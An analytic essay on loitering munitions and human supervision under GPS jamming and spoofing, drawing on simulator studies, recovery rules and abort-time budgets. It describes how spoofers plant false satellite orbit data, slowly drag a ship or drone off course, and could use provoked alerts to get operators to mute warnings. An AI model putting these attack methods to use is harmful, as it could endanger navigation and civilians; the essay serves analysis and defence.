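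The robot's limit on switching shows why such tests matter. To prevent rapid switching, its software allows no more than two changes of level in any ten seconds. If that limit also covers reductions, a robot that has just lost and regained a permission has used both changes, and might have to keep the permission through a new failure. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents, warns that measures against switching must not delay a protective response to a confirmed critical failure. The limit should therefore apply only to increases in level.

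### Fifteen seconds of interference, five seconds without

An enemy can jam intermittently. Suppose 15 seconds of interference alternate with 5 clean seconds while the munition circles over the wood. If the software restores permission at the first clean reading, the munition is permitted to attack for 5 of every 20 seconds. If the software instead requires 30 clean seconds in a row, it never restores permission, because every clean period ends after five.

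The first rule also gives the enemy some control over when the munition can attack. The interference might stop while the munition's camera is pointing at a decoy or a civilian lorry. Oktenli adds that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

The 30-second rule causes only a short delay if the feed has recovered. With one reading a second and a false alarm in one reading out of a thousand, the munition would wait 30.5 seconds on average. In weak interference that spoils one reading in ten at random, the average wait rises to almost four minutes. A wait that long may be appropriate near a village, but it would make a missile defence useless.

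No fixed waiting time is enough by itself, because an enemy who works out the rule can adapt to it. If the clean periods lasted 35 seconds, the 30-second rule would restore permission for the last five seconds of each one. An enemy could also stop jamming and transmit a false position that passes every check. The munition therefore needs evidence from outside the suspect feed, such as a landmark in the camera image.

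### Receivers that only appear to recover

A satellite receiver can give false positions even after interference has stopped. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup listed this among its main concerns in the OPSGROUP report, because pilots may see normal readings and trust the receiver again.

The cause is data stored in the receiver. To calculate its distance from a satellite, a receiver needs to know the satellite's orbit, which the satellite broadcasts with an expiry time. A spoofer can broadcast false orbits for satellites that are still below the horizon, with a time several hours in the future. When the aircraft leaves the area, its receiver picks up the real satellites overhead, and its position and time look correct. An hour or more later, some of the satellites that were below the horizon rise. The receiver combines their real signals with the stored false orbits, which it does not replace because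 they still appear valid. The position error grows as more of these satellites rise.

The workgroup presents this as a plausible worst case and cites a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft was spoofed early in the journey, and its recorded track jumped about for the rest of the flight. A receiver using a mix of good and bad data would explain the jumps. False orbital data for satellites already overhead can cause errors at once, so short flights are not safe either.

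The workgroup advises aircrews to make sure the spoofing has ended and to allow a period of normal readings, for example ten minutes, before relying on the receiver again. The time and date should be right, the ground speed should fit the airspeed, and position and height should be consistent. Even then, the receiver may fail later. In most cases only a hard reset guarantees that it works properly, because an ordinary restart can leave false orbit data in memory. Some receivers had to go back to the manufacturer.

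An airliner on a long flight has time to wait for ten minutes of clean readings, but the munition takes only 22 minutes to reach the wood. If every false alarm restarted the count, getting ten clean minutes would take almost 14 minutes on average. A full reset is quicker, but the receiver then needs 20 to 30 seconds of real signals to download the orbits again. The example's five clean seconds are too few, and a reset during spoofing could load false orbits a second time. On such a short flight, the best rule may be never to trust the satellite receiver again after confirmed spoofing. The munition could still regain permission to attack if its camera matched several landmarks and the operator confirmed them.

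### The objection from continuous jamming

An enemy can exploit a cautious recovery rule. If the weapon loses permission to attack whenever its data become unreliable, the enemy can protect the radar by jamming continuously. The paper on software agents calls a similar tactic an authority-denial attack, in which someone deliberately produces bad evidence so that a system keeps losing its permissions.

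Oktenli replies that leaving the permissions unchanged would not defeat the jamming. The weapon would attack on the same bad data and would only be more likely to hit the wrong thing. He argues that designers should decide before the mission what the weapon can still do with degraded data, which could include navigating, watching the target, moving to a better position, relaying messages or returning. He would also let it attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

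*SCOPE-DT* (2026), a simulation of software agents that lose and regain authority after an incident, offers some support for withdrawing permissions selectively. Suspending all permissions never restored authority too early, but restored it 29 seconds late on average. A method that tracked which permissions depended on the affected parts was 4 seconds late, and restored authority too early in about 1% of cases. The simulation generated these times from assumed models of recovery, so they are weak evidence of how a weapon would perform.

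The lesser permissions only partly answer the objection, because watching the radar does not destroy it. They help if the operator can use the time to find the jammer or send a weapon that needs neither satellites nor a link. Permission to attack with onboard sensors answers the objection more directly. In open country, a munition that recognises the radar with two kinds of camera and finds its own position from landmarks could attack despite the jamming. Beside the village, an attack would also need a current check for civilians. If nobody can see the video and the software cannot make that check reliably, the radar will be safe from this munition for as long as the jamming lasts. A commander who finds that unacceptable has to choose another weapon before launch, because loosening the recovery rule would shift the risk to the people in the houses.

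## Whether people notice false data: the experiments

When software raises an alert, or a label on the screen looks odd, the operator has to judge whether the data are false. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement mostly in simulators, with airline pilots, students and volunteers instead of weapon crews. In some experiments, an alert showed participants where to look. In others, the data became false without any alert, which is harder to deal with and more like the slow spoofing that automatic checks can miss.

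### Checking an alert against the video

An experiment from 2018 most closely resembles the attack on the radar. Each of 36 participants supervised several simulated drones, using a map of the drones' reported positions and live video from whichever drone they selected. They sent the drones to targets, steered them around danger zones that appeared at random, and counted road junctions in the video. Sometimes simulated spoofing made a drone turn 30 to 60 degrees off its course while the map showed a false position. Ten to 20 seconds later, a message warned that the drone might be under attack. Each participant received 15 warnings, seven of which were false alarms.

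To judge a warning, participants compared the video with the map. If the camera showed a coastline where the map showed a town, they could take control of the drone and send it home. They recognised 78% of the real attacks and rejected 84% of the false alarms. Per 100 alerts, rounded to whole numbers, that gives:

| | Participant decides it is an attack | Participant decides it is a false alarm |
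|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 42 | 12 |
| False alarm | 7 | 39 |

The participants were therefore right about 81 times in 100, after only a tutorial and an 18-minute practice session. The right-hand column is less reassuring. Of the 51 alerts that they dismissed, 12 were real, or almost one in four. (On the quiet front in the earlier example, where only 28% of alerts are correct, the same skill would reduce this to about one in eleven, but a third of the missions that the operator stopped would be clean.)

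Twelve of the 36 participants, or a third, lost at least one drone because they misjudged an attack. The published account gives this as 17% of participants, but that figure fits 12 of the 72 test sessions, since each person completed two.

These results show how well participants checked a drone after being alerted. Every attack was followed by an alert and the video was always genuine, so participants knew which drone to examine, when to examine it and which feed to believe. The experimenters deliberately excluded the possibility that a person might not notice an attack at all. Without an alert, an operator has to think of comparing the feeds and keep comparing them for the whole flight.

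The simulated attacks were also fairly crude. In the earlier example, spoofing pushes the munition sideways at 1 metre per second while it flies at 30, which changes its direction by about 2 degrees. In laboratory tests with moving dots, the smallest change of direction people could detect averaged 1.8 degrees. An operator would probably not see such a slight turn in the video, and would have to rely on landmarks.

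The landmarks participants relied on most were unusual road patterns. They were right 86% of the time when they used these, compared with about 80% when they used coastlines or distinctive buildings. They could also fly a suspect drone to a place that was easy to recognise.

### When no alarm sounds

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots without any alarm. The students flew three short flights in a simulated Cessna, and the researchers falsified part of the display on each flight. On a flight to Fort Myers in Florida, false distances and headings led towards the wrong airport. On an approach to Tampa in bad weather, a false course led to the neighbouring runway and the displayed speed was too high. After take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed fell to zero.

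The students took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond, in which time the munition would fly 1.4 kilometres. This may understate how long people usually take. The researchers could not falsify the map on the second screen, so the students could still see the aircraft's true position and track beside the false data, and the researchers acknowledge that this limited the number of errors. Before flying, the students had also answered questions about their trust in GPS and their understanding of its risks, which could have made them suspicious.

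In *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), professional pilots noticed a silent error, but late. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a simulated approach using an instrument landing system, which guides aircraft to the runway by radio. A false signal moved the touchdown point 2 kilometres along the runway, so the aircraft flew about 107 metres too high while the instruments showed a perfect approach.

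All 30 pilots eventually realised that something was wrong. Four corrected their height by eye and landed, and the other 26 broke off the approach, on average 1.1 miles from touchdown with little more than a minute left. Many said everything had seemed fine until they could see the lights beside the runway, which change from red to white when an aircraft is too high. Several thought they would have noticed even later in poor visibility. The pilots knew that the study concerned cyber-attacks, though not which systems would be affected or when, so an unsuspecting crew might do worse.

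At sea, even a crew that expected spoofing failed to notice it. In June 2013, the Texas researcher Todd Humphreys took a team aboard a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (UT Austin News, 2013) describes how two of his students stood on the upper deck and broadcast false GPS signals at the ship's antennas. They slowly raised the signals' power until the receivers followed them, and no alarm went off.

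The false positions then made the yacht appear to have drifted off course. Like the munition's autopilot in the earlier example, the crew steered back towards the planned line, and each correction took the real ship further away from it. After several corrections the yacht was on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the planned one. The chart on the bridge still showed a straight line, although the wake curved and, according to Humphreys, everyone aboard could feel the ship turn.

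The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* adds that the captain and crew knew what was going to happen but could not detect such slight changes of course out of sight of land. This was a demonstration on a single ship, whose crew were hosting the researchers and had no particular reason to resist. It can't provide a detection rate, but it shows that a general expectation of spoofing may not be enough to detect it.

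Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* why the yacht's other instruments might not have helped. A ship's compass and speed log measure its heading and its speed through the water, but not the movement of the water itself, so an attacker can make a slow false drift look like an ocean current.

Radar would be a better check, because crews can compare its echoes with the coastline on the chart. But tides, coarse charts and ordinary measurement errors often cause mismatches even when nothing is wrong, so many crews either don't make the comparison or wouldn't trust it. An operator could easily come to ignore a camera check for similar reasons, if the stored images were old and the software reported a mismatch whenever trees had been cut down.

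### Noticing an anomaly and diagnosing spoofing

The 46.7 seconds is how long the students took to respond to something odd, and most had not worked out the cause by then. According to Durieux and colleagues, all 30 seem to have assumed at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed.

That was a sensible guess, because on two of the three flights the researchers falsified the indicated airspeed, which aircraft normally measure from air pressure rather than satellite signals. The false readings therefore looked more like a broken instrument than spoofing. But some of the students then started the procedure for the wrong fault and overlooked a second speed indicator and an engine gauge that were both correct. A few came close to stalling or dived steeply to regain speed they had never lost.

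The researchers also recorded signs of bias. The most common was confirmation bias, which here meant looking only for evidence that supported a first guess. It appeared about equally at all levels of experience. However, a single observer judged whether each student showed bias, nobody checked those judgements, and the researchers treat the results as ideas for further study.

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, found that professional pilots under a simulated attack also did not consider a cyber-attack when they tried to explain what they saw. The researchers draw on a theory that people detect deception by noticing something that contradicts their expectations, thinking of possible explanations, testing each one and reaching an overall judgement. Someone who never thinks of deception therefore cannot confirm it, however carefully they test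 the other explanations.

An operator can do the right thing without a correct diagnosis. After the false landing signal in the study by Smith and colleagues, eight of the pilots concluded that only the vertical guidance was wrong and used the horizontal guidance for their next approach. Eleven could not isolate the problem, so they stopped using the landing system altogether and relied on satellite navigation or instructions from a controller with radar. Both groups avoided using the false signal on that approach.

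The diagnosis matters more afterwards. An operator who believes one receiver has failed may switch to a spare that accepts the same false signal, while one who suspects spoofing will look for a position fix that doesn't depend on satellites.

### True warnings and false ones

Gontar and colleagues directly tested the effect of a warning, and told the pilots that the study was about cockpit design. The pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand, navigating by a radio beacon, and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching it. For some pilots, the researchers made the beacon's needle swing round when the aircraft was 8 miles away, as if it had just passed over the beacon. A pilot who trusted the needle would turn at once, much too early.

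Each pilot flew the route once with a warning from air traffic control and once without. The controller said the aircraft might be under a cyber-attack and allowed no further radio contact, so the pilots could not ask questions. The table shows how many of the 21 pilots in the analysis turned at the right place.

| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False beacon signal | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
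| Correct beacon signal | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

A true warning seems to have helped pilots, but a false one seems to have led three of them to doubt a working beacon. Neither difference was statistically significant in such small groups. Overall, pilots made 15 correct decisions out of 21 with a warning and 15 without, so the two differences cancelled out. A warning like this could do more harm than good on a front where most alerts are false.

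The wording of the message may have been part of the problem. It placed the fault in the aircraft's own systems, although the false signal came from a beacon on the ground, and it did not mention any instrument. Several pilots said afterwards that they had wanted to know which components were affected. A message such as "satellite and camera positions differ by 600 metres" would give the operator of a munition two positions to compare, while "possible cyber-attack" could lead them to search every display.

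That search takes attention away from other work. After a false warning, the pilots' share of glances at the basic flying instruments fell from 60% to 39%. A false warning also raised their workload rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 24 on a normal flight to 37. When the beacon signal was false, a correct warning lowered the rating from 49 to 42.

Repeated false alarms had a stronger effect in the other two scenarios that Smith and colleagues simulated. In one, a false "pull up" alarm sounded about 500 feet above the ground as the aircraft came in to land. Twenty of the 30 pilots climbed away, most of them almost automatically, because their training requires it. On the next approach, only one of those 20 obeyed the alarm, eight ignored it, and 11 had switched the system off.

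In the other scenario, imaginary aircraft approached repeatedly and set off the collision-avoidance system. Pilots obeyed an average of four or five instructions to climb or descend before they reduced the system's alerts. By the end of the flight, 26 of the 30 had done so, including 11 who had switched it off completely. Most had realised the aircraft weren't real, but they could not be sure the next one would be false too, and each alarm interrupted their other work.

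An enemy could exploit this by using a jammer to trigger harmless alerts from the weapon's integrity checks early in the flight. Enough of them might persuade the operator to silence the alerts before the spoofing began. This is a reason to let operators mute a particular alert for a short time, and to keep the comparison behind it on the screen while it is muted.

People also differ in whether they obey a warning they cannot easily check. For a master's thesis in Tallinn, *Ghost Injection Attack on Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Equipped Drones*, Alhaddad (2021) asked 50 people to fly a simulated drone carrying a donor organ to a hospital. They received up to three false warnings of an approaching aircraft, with instructions to land immediately. Of the 41 participants in the analysis, 20 landed and 21 carried on.

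Alhaddad left out another eight people who had carried on, because they found the scenario too unrealistic to show what they would really do. With them included, 29 out of 49 ignored the warnings. All 17 Estonians in the analysis landed, but only three of the 24 people from other countries did, a difference the experiment does not explain. The experiment is better evidence about obedience than about detection, because everyone saw the same messages, so the decision must have depended largely on what each person thought they should do when a patient's life was at stake.

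Better timing can make alerts more useful. In another flight-simulator experiment, software tracked participants' eyes and adapted its alerts to what they appeared to have missed. Participants detected changes sooner, and their detection times varied less. Their opinions of the system were mixed, partly because it gave false alerts and they could not always tell why it had reacted.

### Automation bias

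Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The pilots who obeyed the false "pull up" alarm are not a clear example, because their procedures required them to obey it. To measure the bias, an experiment has to give people wrong advice from a machine, along with enough evidence to see that the advice is wrong. It also has to compare their answers with those of people who got no advice or got the same advice from a person.

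*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies this method to a military task and compares people from the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They give a first answer, see a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and can then change their answer. The recommendation may be right or wrong, and the adviser may be confident or not. In a control condition, participants see no recommendation.

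People who change a correct answer after wrong advice have trusted the adviser over their own judgment. Comparing human and machine advisers distinguishes a special trust in machines from a general willingness to take advice. The same design can measure the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. An operator makes this error by dismissing a correct spoofing alert on the grounds that the software is always raising alerts.

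Participants in this task form their own opinion before they see the recommendation, whereas the operator over the wood never sees a vehicle without the recognition model's label. The task may therefore underestimate how strongly a label influences an operator. A designer could try the same order as a safeguard, by showing the operator the plain image for a few seconds and asking what it is before revealing the label.

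The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Bhatti and Humphreys recount, shows how people can explain away evidence. Soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit began to estimate the position from compass and speed alone, and the crew did not notice. Its estimate was eventually wrong by 31 kilometres. Near Nantucket the crew mistook one buoy for another and disregarded the absence of a second. They kept trusting the display even when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and minutes later the ship ran aground.

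No enemy was involved, and one accident doesn't show how common such errors are. But the crew had good reason to trust the system, which had been extremely reliable until then. Simulators can't easily reproduce that kind of trust. A participant who has used a display for half an hour has much less reason to trust it than a crew that has relied on it for years, so experiments may well overestimate how quickly experienced operators become suspicious.

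### Does experience help?

In the study by Durieux and colleagues, the seven beginners took an average of 52.3 seconds to respond, the 14 intermediate students 46.9 seconds, and the nine most advanced 42.0 seconds. The advanced students also divided their attention more evenly among the instruments and were more likely to radio for help when unsure.

The researchers report that the differences in response time are statistically significant, but there is something wrong with the test. It calculates a number, F, by dividing the variation between the groups by the variation within them. With three groups and 30 people, F must exceed about 3.35 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The paper gives a threshold of 7.71, which would be correct for two groups with six measurements in total. (For another test on the same three groups it uses 2.51, the correct value for a more lenient 10% level.)

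The reported F of 221.9 is hard to believe. If each student contributed one response time, the group averages could produce such a high F only if the standard deviation within each group was about one second. People who take 40 or 50 seconds to notice something normally differ by more than that. More experienced students may have been faster, but this test is not good evidence for it.

The Munich pilots who received the false beacon signal had flown an average of about 6,100 hours, yet six out of ten turned at the wrong place when they had no warning. The other group averaged 950 hours but never received the false signal, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra experience helped.

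Alhaddad found no sign that flying experience affected the decision to land, but 39 of the 50 participants had none. In the experiment with several drones, people who played more video games judged alerts better, but this result depends on few people, as only two participants played daily. Seven of the 12 participants who lost drones had little or no gaming experience, close to the proportion among all participants.

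Practice with false data might help more than flying hours, although none of these experiments compared a trained group with an untrained one. Of the 30 airline pilots who faced the three cyber-attacks, 28 thought simulator training for such attacks would be valuable. Some also warned that bad training could teach pilots to distrust instruments that work. Operators would therefore need to practise with accurate data as well as false data, and learn to let a justified attack continue.

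### Workload and long, quiet flights

The experiment with several drones also varied the workload. In one session participants supervised three drones and received six alerts, and in the other they supervised six drones and received nine. They judged the alerts about equally well in both. But the average damage to their drones in danger zones rose from 9.6 to 31.4 points, so participants seem to have kept up with the alerts by neglecting the flying.

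This is some reason for optimism about alerts, which can direct a busy person's attention to the right drone, but not a good reason to give an operator more weapons. Participants who spent longer counting junctions recognised fewer attacks, and without alerts nothing would have drawn them back to the drone with the false position.

Participants who took longer over their judgements were less often right. Difficult cases take longer, and people who are unsure of what they see are likely to be both slow and wrong, so this result does not show that operators would do better by deciding quickly.

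The operator of a single munition may have the opposite problem. During the 22-minute flight to the wood, the dot stays on the line and the video shows fields, and the same may have been true of the last 50 flights. People find it hard to watch attentively for something that almost never happens. The drone experiment did not examine this, and its 18-minute sessions were full of tasks and alerts. Even so, participants who did the busier session first counted junctions more accurately overall than those who did it later, when they may already have been tired.

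### From the cockpit to the weapon

The experiments with pilots probably overestimate how readily weapon operators would stop. Airline pilots who have doubts can climb away and try again, which is safe and familiar. The 26 who abandoned the false approach lost no more than time and fuel. An operator who sends the munition round in a circle may lose the radar and have to explain to a commander why it escaped. Under that pressure, a person could notice the same discrepancy as the pilots and still carry on, as more than half of the people with the donor organ did when they received a warning.

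The experiments may underestimate operators in another respect. The pilots in Munich had no reason to expect an attack in 2018, whereas a Ukrainian or Russian drone crew in 2026 expects jamming on almost every flight. That crew should think of deception much sooner. But it also sees far more ordinary interference, and may get used to odd readings that would alarm an airline pilot.

The largest difference is that the people in the experiments had an independent view to check the data against. The drone participants had genuine video and the airline pilots had the runway lights, but over the wood, cloud may hide every landmark, or the radar may be a decoy. The 78% detection rate should not be applied to either situation, since nobody in that experiment had to recognise a decoy or work without a picture.

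Armed forces could use routine exercises to measure what these experiments leave out. Testers could introduce a slow false drift on a few flights, without an alert and without telling the operators which ones. The operators would use their normal screens for as long as a real mission lasts, and some of the tests would include cloud or a decoy. Testers would have to count the attacks that operators stopped when the data was accurate as well as the false data they missed, because otherwise an operator who stopped every attack would get a perfect score.

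## Whether there is time to stop the attack

An operator who recognises false data still has to stop the weapon in time. First the false data must produce a sign on the screen. The operator has to notice the sign, check it against another source, and decide to stop the attack or ask someone who has the authority. The command then crosses the data link, and the weapon needs a moment to carry it out. If all this takes longer than the weapon takes to reach the point after which nobody can stop it, the attack goes ahead even if nobody made a mistake.

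### A time budget for the attack on the radar

Suppose a munition flying at 30 metres per second is 3 kilometres from its target when a clear sign of false data appears. It will hit in 100 seconds. The student pilots in the flight simulator took an average of 47 seconds to respond to false readings without an alarm. If the operator takes as long, and assuming another 10 seconds for the decision and 2 for the command to reach the munition, the order to stop arrives after 59 seconds, 41 seconds before impact. If the sign appears at 1.5 kilometres, the munition hits after 50 seconds and the order arrives 9 seconds too late.

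That operator stops the attack without checking whether the sign is real. The table adds a 20-second comparison of the video with a map, and an automatic alert that comes 15 seconds after the sign.

| | Time needed | Sign at 3 km (100 seconds left) | Sign at 1.5 km (50 seconds left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices unaided, does not check | 59 s | 41 s to spare | 9 s late |
| Notices unaided, checks | 79 s | 21 s to spare | 29 s late |
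| Receives an alert, checks | 47 s | 53 s to spare | 3 s to spare |

The alert saves 32 seconds of noticing, which more than pays for the check.

A slow drift may produce no sign at first. In the earlier example, a camera check needed 74 seconds to detect a drift of 1 metre per second. If that drift begins 3 kilometres from the target, only 26 seconds remain when the alert comes. Checking, deciding and transmitting take 32 seconds, so the order to stop arrives 6 seconds late. Such a late drift can move the munition by only 100 metres before impact, which matters near a house but hardly at all in open country. A drift that begins 20 minutes earlier is more dangerous, but the software and the operator have far more time to detect it.

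The 10-second decision time applies only if the operator can decide alone. If a call to the commander adds 30 seconds, an operator alerted at 1.5 kilometres is 27 seconds late instead of 3 seconds early. Armed forces can avoid this delay by letting operators stop an attack on their own authority and requiring permission only to resume it.

### The last seconds of the dive

The table counts the seconds to impact, but the munition needs room to pull out of its dive. The height it loses is roughly:

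height = speed² ÷ upward acceleration × (1 − cosine of the dive angle)

A weapon diving at 45 degrees and 30 metres per second needs 26 metres of height to pull out, assuming an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared. It passes that height 1.2 seconds before impact. At 60 metres per second, it needs four times the height, which it passes 2.5 seconds before impact.

The radio link may fail earlier. Some loitering munitions, including the Switchblade, use a line-of-sight link. If the operator's antenna is near the ground and 40 kilometres away across flat country, the curve of the Earth hides the munition once it drops below about 94 metres. In the slower dive this happens 4.4 seconds before impact, so an order due 3 seconds before impact would not arrive. A relay drone would prevent this, but hills and trees would block the link sooner.

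Jamming can make even an hour's margin useless, because the order to stop cannot arrive while the link is down. If an enemy cuts the link halfway through the 100-second approach, the order due after 59 seconds does not arrive, and the 41 seconds to spare help only if the link returns in that time.

There is little public information about how late an operator can call off a real weapon. AeroVironment (2020) advertises that operators of its Switchblade can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and then attack again. The reference entry *AeroVironment Switchblade* gives the limit for the smaller model, the Switchblade 300, as a few seconds before impact. Neither source gives a measured time, but the calculation above suggests that a few seconds is plausible for a small, slow munition with a good link.

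*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 types of loitering munition, most of which have some way to abort an attack, according to manufacturers or other sources. These claims come from public material, largely marketing, and do not show how well the abort functions work under jamming. Two of these munitions, the Harpy and the similar Chien Hsiang, have no camera. They automatically break off and resume circling if the target radar's signal disappears, but this does not protect a civilian radar that keeps transmitting. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) adds that it may be impossible to recall a Harpy, which can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours.

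The clearest account of an attack stopped late involves an older weapon, the AGM-130, which a crew member steers using its infrared picture. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched one at the supposed position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later clearly showed a church and nothing that anyone could identify as a radar.

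This crew took about nine seconds to notice, decide and act, compared with 59 in the time budget. The officer was already studying a single picture, had the controls in hand and decided without asking anyone. The false information was also easy for a person to recognise as false at a glance. One success doesn't show how often crews manage this, and a plywood decoy radar would have given the officer no reason to turn the weapon away.

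### How long air-defence crews have

Air-defence crews often have less than the 20 seconds allowed above for a check. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) collects the following figures from manufacturers, trade publications, news reports and official investigations.

| System or crew | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Several short-range systems, including Goalkeeper and Pantsir-S1 | About 6 seconds | Detection to firing in automatic mode |
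| Tor-M1 | As little as 8 seconds | Identifying a target to launch |
| S-400 | 9–10 seconds | Response time of the system |
| Patriot in automatic mode | A few seconds | The operator's chance to veto |
| Tor-M1 crew in Tehran, 2020 | About 10 seconds | Interpreting the radar data |
| Crew of the USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | About 4 minutes | First radar contact to the decision to fire |

The figures for the first three systems show how fast the equipment can work. A crew that detects a distant aircraft may have longer if it keeps the weapon in manual mode. In automatic mode, however, the response time is roughly the time a person has to object. The S-400 can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. If they all appeared together, ten seconds would give the operator less than 0.3 seconds for each.

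Operators can rarely ask for authority in the time available. The Tor-M1 crew tried to reach its superiors before firing but could not get through, because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. More time does not guarantee a good decision either. The *Vincennes* crew had four minutes, longer than any total in the time budget, and still shot down an airliner.

If a weapon needs approval to fire and its crew can't decide in time, it does not fire, and a real missile may get through. If the weapon fires unless someone objects, the same indecision can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the American military began requiring specific authorisation from the air force before each engagement. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote that this decision "took Patriot out of the fight",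 because ballistic missiles left too little time to ask.

ARI, an American group, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision, based partly on research into how quickly drivers of automated cars understand a traffic scene. It says people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and gain little after seven. But drivers see the real road, so five seconds may be enough for them to spot a pedestrian, while an operator probably needs longer to discover that a position on a screen is false. ARI also argues that operators cannot assess and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of five. It presents five seconds as the shortest time in which judgement is possible, and would let commanders waive the minimum if they notified Congress.

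A person can sometimes approve each target even when incoming weapons arrive quickly. The American C-RAM system protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its software blocks fire around friendly aircraft, and a person still confirms each target before the gun shoots. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries have comparable defences with a mode that does not wait for this approval.

Air-defence crews have an advantage over the operator of a munition because they usually sit beside the weapon or on the same ship, connected to it by cable. They can physically switch it off even if the radio is jammed.

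### Damage before a person regains control

Scharre argues that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends on more than how often it fails. Its "damage potential" is the harm it could do between the start of a failure and the moment a person corrects it. This depends on its warhead, its range, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how long the correction takes. In simplified form:

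wrong attacks = attacks per hour × hours until a person intervenes, up to the ammunition on board

He compares the Harpy with a hypothetical drone that uses the same radar-seeking equipment but carries several missiles. If the equipment mistakes civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy can destroy only one wrong target. A drone with six missiles that attacks every ten minutes would use them all within an hour. If a person regained control after 25 minutes, it would have attacked twice. The munition over the wood can make at most one wrong attack, and the time budget determines whether the operator can prevent it.

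One objection is that this measures the worst case and ignores how likely it is. A weapon that almost never errs might do less harm over a whole war than people who make frequent small mistakes. Scharre answers that nobody can estimate rare failures reliably. Before the *Challenger* accident, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Rare failures also add up over many encounters. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft in each encounter would make about 100 such attacks in a million encounters.

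The worst case is a sound basis for limiting ammunition, area and flight time, because a commander can count the missiles on a drone and measure its range, whereas any estimate of how it will fail against a new kind of spoofing is partly guesswork. It is less useful for deciding whether to use a weapon at all, since people also die when a defence stops too readily. Scharre accepts this and asks militaries to weigh the danger against the weapon's value.

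The argument has a more serious weakness when the data are false, because the harm continues until someone realises something is wrong, and good spoofing may give no sign of it. The operator of a supervised drone could watch it attack six wrong targets and see six successes on the map. In that case the drone's damage potential is the same as if nobody were supervising it, even though the operator has a working link and a stop button.

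People may also notice a problem without finding the right remedy. In Scharre's example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the staff knew within seconds that something was wrong but took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. A munition's operator is better off in this respect, because the order to stop works whatever the cause of the fault.

### When several weapons share one fault

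Munitions running identical software tend to make identical mistakes. If 20 munitions each have a 5% chance of attacking the wrong target, they will make one wrong attack on average, whether or not the errors are related. The chance of five or more wrong attacks is about 0.3% if the errors are unrelated, but if they all come from one shared fault, there is a 5% chance that all 20 munitions hit the wrong targets.

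Scharre sees human variety as a protection, since thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. That protection is much weaker when they all look at the same false data, because 20 operators whose maps show the village in the wrong place may well make the same error.

Spacing the attacks also gives the operator time to stop later ones. If 20 munitions arrive two minutes apart, and a second drone films the first munition hitting the wrong building, an operator who needs 59 seconds can still call off the other 19, which would be impossible if they all arrived within ten seconds. Scharre compares a person who approves each attack separately to a circuit breaker, because one error then does not lead automatically to the next. But munitions that arrive one at a time are easier to shoot down, and after the first explosion everyone else knows to move.

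The time available also depends on whether the operator can stop several munitions with one command. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once, which Bode and Watts cite as a case where the operator could become overloaded. If a shared fault set off ten alerts together, and the operator spent 30 seconds assessing each, the last munition would receive its order after more than five minutes. A single command to all ten could arrive after 47 seconds, but the operator would have checked only one munition before calling off the other nine attacks.

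### What extra time costs

An alert that comes ten seconds sooner gives the operator as much extra time as lengthening the approach by 300 metres, and it uses no extra fuel. But earlier alerts usually cause more false alarms, and many of the airline pilots learned to ignore the alarms or switched them off.

Lengthening the munition's approach by one kilometre gives the operator another 33 seconds to stop the attack. Flying a full circle with a radius of 200 metres adds 42 seconds, but a lorry driving at 30 kilometres an hour moves 350 metres in that time. The delay also uses fuel and gives air defences longer to shoot at the munition. An air-defence crew can gain time by detecting aircraft further away. The *Vincennes* had a long-range radar for this purpose, but lost much of the benefit by operating close to an airfield.

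If software automatically breaks off the attack as soon as the alert comes, nobody has to notice the alert, decide to stop or send a command. In the example at 1.5 kilometres, the munition would begin to turn away with 35 seconds left, even without a link. However, false alarms, including any that the enemy provokes, would interrupt justified attacks. Stock exchanges accept a similar drawback. Their automatic halts, which stop trading when prices fall too fast, were triggered more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. But unlike a trading halt, which applies to everyone, an automatic stop would not affect the enemy's weapons.

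Giving each operator fewer weapons to watch shortens the longest delay before the operator sees a sign of jamming or spoofing. An operator who looks at ten video feeds in turn, for five seconds each, may not see a sign on one of them for up to 45 seconds. With two feeds, the longest delay is five seconds. But ten munitions then need five trained operators instead of one, and a military short of crews will launch fewer munitions or leave more of them unsupervised.

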